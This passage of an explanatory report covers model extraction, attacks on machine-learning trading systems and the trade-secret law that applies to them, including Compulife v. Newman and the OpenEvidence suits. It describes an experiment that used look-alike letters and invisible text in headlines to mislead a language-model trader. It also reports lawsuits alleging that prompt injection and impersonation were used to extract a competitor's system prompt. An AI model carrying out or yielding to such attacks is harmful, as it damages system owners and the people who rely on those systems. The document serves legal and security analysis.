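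Clarke added that she wasn't deciding whether the conduct was right, or whether it broke laws that the prosecutors hadn't used. Nor did she have to decide how the brothers had come to understand the bots. Her ruling relied partly on the absence of a regulated market with rules against such conduct, whereas the Oslo exchange was regulated. The two acquittals also rest on different grounds, because the Norwegian traders had done what the statute described but were acquitted under an unwritten exception, while the Americans, in Clarke's view, had not done what the fraud statute described.

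### Experiments on machine-learning traders

Recent experiments on trading models have mostly tried to make them lose money. In *Adversarial News and Lost Profits*, Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov (2026) built a simulated trading system that combined a forecast from past prices with a language model's reading of news headlines. Their attacker could alter the headlines about one share on one day in ways a human reader wouldn't notice.

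One method replaced letters in the company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so that the model failed to link the headline to the share. This worked 99% of the time on the main language model tested. The other method added invisible text that reversed the tone of the headline, for example by mentioning heavy losses, and worked 67% of the time. In a 14-month simulation, a single day of altered headlines cut the system's cumulative return by about 3.5% on average. In the worst case, annual returns fell by 17.7 percentage points. The system usually still made a profit, so its owner might not have noticed the attack.

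The attacker in this experiment learns nothing new about the system. Rizvani and colleagues assume the attacker already knows that the system reads headlines, matches them to companies and scores their tone. The attacker also knows one share that the system trades, perhaps from its earlier trades, but not the model's parameters, its training data or the rest of its portfolio. Like spoofing, the attack needs a correct guess about one feature.

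An attacker could in principle use the same trick as a query, changing only a headline and watching whether the system traded. A clear reaction would show that headlines affected its trades. But the experiment measured returns, which are usually visible only to the system's owner. In a real market, the attacker would have to pick out the system's orders from everyone else's, and publishing false financial news would also bring legal trouble.

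Other work on trading models has similar aims. A 2025 attack altered the price data that a simpler version of the system relied on. Zeng and colleagues describe attacks that use a substitute model to find inputs that mislead a private trading system, much as Papernot and colleagues did with image classifiers. Zeng and colleagues sort attacks on financial AI into 17 types, from corrupted training data to faked identity checks, but do not include recovering a secret rule.

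There is little research on attacks of any kind against trading models. Rizvani and colleagues cite a review of about 7,000 papers from 2013 to 2023 that found only six on trading systems under manipulation. Their own search of more than 25,000 papers, most of them from 2020 to 2025, found no work they didn't already know about. Secrecy is probably part of the reason, since Zeng and colleagues note that private data and systems make results in finance hard to reproduce.

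## What trade-secret and contract law protect

Whether the owner of a secret rule can stop other people from working it out is mainly a question of trade-secret law, which protects information against people who obtain it improperly but not those who discover it by fair means. The courts in the Norwegian and American trading cases did not have to decide this question, because those cases were about market manipulation and fraud.

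### What makes a rule a trade secret

The main federal trade-secret statute in the United States is the Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016, part of the federal criminal code (*Title 18*, GovInfo). Section 1839(3) covers all kinds of business, financial and technical information, including formulas, methods and programs. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and the information must have economic value because others who could profit from it don't generally know it and can't readily find it out by proper means.

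The lender's rule, 3a − 2b + 0c > 6, could qualify as a trade secret because it is a formula. The fact that the rule ignores age might also qualify by itself, if a competitor could profit from knowing it.

The second condition is a problem for owners of simple models. Four queries can recover the lender's rule if the service returns exact scores. If querying is a proper means, a defendant can argue that anyone could readily have found the rule out, so it was never a trade secret. This argument is much weaker for a neural network that takes billions of queries to recover. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns in *Reverse Engineering in the Age of AI* that better AI tools may make more business information "readily ascertainable".

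The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* has a similar definition. According to WIPO, the United Nations agency for intellectual property, the information must be secret, have commercial value because it is secret, and be protected by reasonable steps. A combination can be secret even if its parts are not. Everyone in banking knows that lenders consider income and debt, but this lender's exact weights could still be secret.

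### Discovering a secret lawfully

Under section 1839(6) of the American statute, improper means of acquiring a secret include theft, bribery, misrepresentation, breach of a duty to maintain secrecy, and electronic espionage, but not reverse engineering, independent derivation or "any other lawful means of acquisition". State laws have the same exception, according to the ABA's *Reverse Engineering* (2017). Two lenders who independently arrive at the same rule can therefore both keep it as a trade secret, and neither can stop the other from using it.

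Article 3 of the EU directive also permits independent discovery. It allows people to observe, study, disassemble or test a product that is available to the public, or one lawfully in their possession if they have no "legally valid duty" to limit the acquisition of the secret. The American exception doesn't contain that phrase. The European wording doesn't make clear whether a contractual ban also matters when the product is available to the public.

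Article 4, which Arcidiacono (2016) quotes, makes it unlawful to access or copy files without authorisation if they contain the secret or someone could deduce it from them. It also covers any other conduct "contrary to honest commercial practices", which leaves courts considerable discretion.

### Is querying a service reverse engineering?

In Beck Reed Riden's *Understanding AI Distillation In The Trade Secret Context*, the lawyer Sarah Tishler describes two views of companies that train a model on the answers of a competitor's model. One is that a customer who pays for access and studies the answers is like someone who buys a machine and takes it apart. The other is that the buyer of a machine receives the whole machine, whereas the model's owner has released only answers and deliberately withheld the model.

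The second argument doesn't seem strong enough by itself, because reverse engineering usually uncovers something the maker chose not to disclose, and the law permits it anyway. The owner has a better argument if the customer promised not to reverse-engineer the model. OpenAI's terms of service, for example, forbid customers from using its outputs to develop "imitation frontier AI models", and Anthropic's terms contain similar restrictions. Tishler thinks it is unsettled whether breaking such terms makes reverse engineering an improper means, and knows of no published decision that directly addresses the question.

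Each side can find support in the American statute. Its list of improper means includes breaching a duty to maintain secrecy, but a promise not to build a competing model isn't obviously a promise to keep anything secret. The owner could reply that the words "any other lawful means" imply that the reverse engineering must itself be lawful.

An owner whose trade-secret claim fails may still win for breach of contract, which doesn't require proof that the rule was secret. But a contract normally binds only the people who agreed to it. If a customer passes a copy of the model to someone else, the owner will probably need trade-secret law to sue that person, and must show that the person knew, or had reason to know, that the secret had been obtained improperly. Tishler points out that this test becomes awkward when a start-up builds on a model that anyone can download and later learns that the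 model's developer had copied it.

### Compulife v. Newman

The closest American precedent concerns life-insurance quotes. Compulife sold comparison software that relied on an encrypted database of insurers' rates, some of which weren't public. Anyone could get an unlimited number of individual quotes from its website. A group of competitors had a hacker collect quotes with a bot and used them on their own websites. By Tishler's account, the bot collected more than 43 million quotes in four days.

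In *Compulife Software Inc. v. Moses Newman*, the first trial judge ruled for Compulife's competitors because each quote was publicly available. The Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, rejected that reasoning in 2020. The judges reasoned that taking enough public quotes must at some point amount to taking the database itself, or the law could not protect compilations at all. They also thought the method mattered, because Compulife had implicitly allowed people to look up as many quotes as they humanly could, but a bot can collect far more.

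The judges compared this with a 1970 case in which photographers flew over a DuPont methanol plant and took pictures that could have revealed a secret process. The photographers argued that they had broken no aviation rule and breached no confidential relationship, but the court still found their method improper.

The 2020 decision left open whether Compulife's competitors had broken the law. The judges sent the case back for the trial court to decide whether the competitors had taken enough of the database and whether their methods were improper. The trial court found for Compulife, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the trade-secret judgment in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (2024). The competitors had to pay $184,225.87 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages.

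The judges stressed in 2024 that automated collection "may be perfectly legitimate", but they considered it deceptive that the competitors had copied the arrangement of Compulife's code to make the bot's requests work. The trial court had estimated that the bot took between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes, and nobody knew what share of the database that was. The judges still accepted that the competitors had acquired the secret, because the competitors had taken enough to threaten Compulife's business and Compulife's sales had fallen.

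The litigation continued over copyright, and in *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman* (2025) the trial court in the Southern District of Florida ruled that copyright did not protect the arrangement of the code. The ruling left the trade-secret judgment in place.

The trade-secret reasoning has critics. IPWatchdog's *Improper Means* (2020) calls the first appeal decision "very dubious" and says that little authority supports it. *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring* (McCarthy, 2020) describes the decision as the first from a federal appeals court in more than half a decade to expand liability for automated collection.

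The Compulife decision is an uncertain guide to model extraction. Compulife's competitors collected stored rates and didn't infer a hidden rule. They didn't argue in the first appeal that they had reverse-engineered anything, so the judges didn't consider that defence. The court's comparison between a bot and a human is also little help to the owner of a simple model, because a person could send by hand the few dozen queries needed to recover it. The reasoning fits a campaign of millions of queries much better, so the models that are easiest to recover may get the least protection from it.

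### Lawsuits over hidden instructions

The first lawsuits about extracting secrets from language models concerned system prompts (text that tells a model how to behave and that users don't normally see) rather than model weights. In February 2025, OpenEvidence, which runs a medical question-answering service, sued its competitor Pathway Medical in Massachusetts. It alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of "prompt injection" attacks (inputs written to make a model ignore its restrictions) to obtain OpenEvidence's system prompt.

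Pathway asked the court in June to dismiss the case. It argued that querying a public interface is lawful reverse engineering, according to JD Supra's *Defending the Algorithm*. It also accused OpenEvidence of opening accounts on Pathway's service under false pretences, as *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* reports.

No court ruled on OpenEvidence's claims against Pathway. OpenEvidence dropped its trade-secret and copyright claims in August and kept its contract claim, according to Steptoe's *Refining IP Strategy for AI Models*. In October it withdrew the whole suit after another competitor, Doximity, bought Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) notes that the withdrawal was without prejudice, so OpenEvidence could raise the allegations again.

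OpenEvidence had also sued Doximity in June 2025. According to the law firm Troutman (2025), the suit alleges that a competitor posed as a medical professional to trick the model into revealing its system prompt. Law360's *OpenEvidence Inc. v. Doximity, Inc. et al* (2025) reports that Doximity asked the court to dismiss the case in September. A third suit accused Veracity Health of breaking OpenEvidence's terms of service, and the parties told the court on 31 October that they had settled. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health* (2025) reports that this left only the Doximity case, which was still open in early November 2025.

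Steptoe regards it as unresolved whether malicious prompts can be an improper means of acquiring a trade secret. Greenberg Traurig writes that courts have held that they can be, but this seems overstated because the prompt-injection case it describes consisted only of allegations.

### Official measures against copying

Governments have so far made more accusations than rules about copying models. In April 2026, the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy accused China of "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to distill American models, according to Tishler. The American security agencies' advisory in September made similar accusations, but neither statement is a court finding.

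By mid-October, the US government had not put Chinese developers on its Entity List, which restricts exports to named organisations, over the alleged copying. It also had not issued a comprehensive policy on distillation, according to Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*. In November, it restricted Chinese companies' access to overseas data centres. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) distinguishes these rules from the technical blocks that OpenAI and Anthropic introduced. The rules limit computing power and don't define when querying a model is unlawful. However, distillation could weaken American limits on chip sales, as Reuters' *China Taps US AI Models To Train Homegrown Rivals* (2026) points out.

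Copying also happens between companies in the same country. Elon Musk testified in 2026 that his company xAI had "partly" distilled OpenAI's models. The case was about a charitable trust, so his admission didn't lead to a ruling on whether distillation is lawful.

### A rival infers a fund's rule from public trades

Suppose a rival studies public records and works out that a fund buys a shipping company's shares whenever they fall by 2%. The fund would probably have no trade-secret claim in the United States, because the rival has deceived nobody and broken no duty. The result is probably the same in the EU, where the rival could defend this as independent discovery or an honest commercial practice. The result would change if the rival had persuaded the fund's broker to reveal confidential orders.

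If the rival doesn't disclose the rule, it is still not generally known, so the fund can keep its trade secret and could sue an employee who sold the rule to a third firm. That protection ends if the rival publishes the rule.

A rival who trades to provoke the fund's program also has to consider market-manipulation law, as in the Norwegian case.

### A paying customer reconstructs a credit score

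Suppose a mortgage broker pays for the lender's scoring service and recovers the formula by submitting applications for four invented people from its own account. If the contract allows test applications and doesn't forbid reverse engineering, the broker has a strong defence in the United States. In the EU, the broker would also have to show that a remote service counts as a "product or object", since the broker never possesses the model.

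If the contract forbids reconstruction, the lender has a good claim for breach of contract wherever that term is valid. Its trade-secret claim is less certain. An American court would have to decide whether breaking the term made the broker's method improper, while a European court could treat the term as a "legally valid duty" that removes the exception for testing. If the contract requires every applicant to be real, the lender could also argue that the invented applicants were misrepresentations.

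### A competitor copies a model through false accounts

The owner has the strongest case against a competitor who, for example, opens 100 accounts under false names, sends 45,000 queries and trains a substitute classifier on the answers. US law lists misrepresentation as an improper means of acquiring a trade secret, and a European court could easily find the conduct contrary to honest commercial practices.

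If a competitor opened accounts under false names to query a classifier, the classifier's owner wouldn't lose a trade-secret claim just because the deception worked. One of Compulife's competitors had gained access to its software with a misleading email, and the Eleventh Circuit held that Compulife's precautions were reasonable even though it hadn't verified his statements. The competitor querying the classifier could answer that anyone was allowed to open an account, so the false names gave it no access it couldn't have gotten honestly. That answer would be weak if the owner's terms excluded competitors or limited each customer to one account.

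The owner must also show that the competitor acquired the secret. A substitute usually has different weights from the target, so an owner that claims only the weights as its secret could lose. The owner would do better to claim, more broadly, what the model has learned, but courts haven't settled whether that can be a trade secret. The competitor might also say it used the target's answers to test its own model rather than to train it, and Tishler notes that the two activities look alike from outside.

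The American statute applies to a foreign competitor's conduct abroad only if an act in furtherance of the offence took place in the United States. The owner could argue that sending queries to American servers was such an act.
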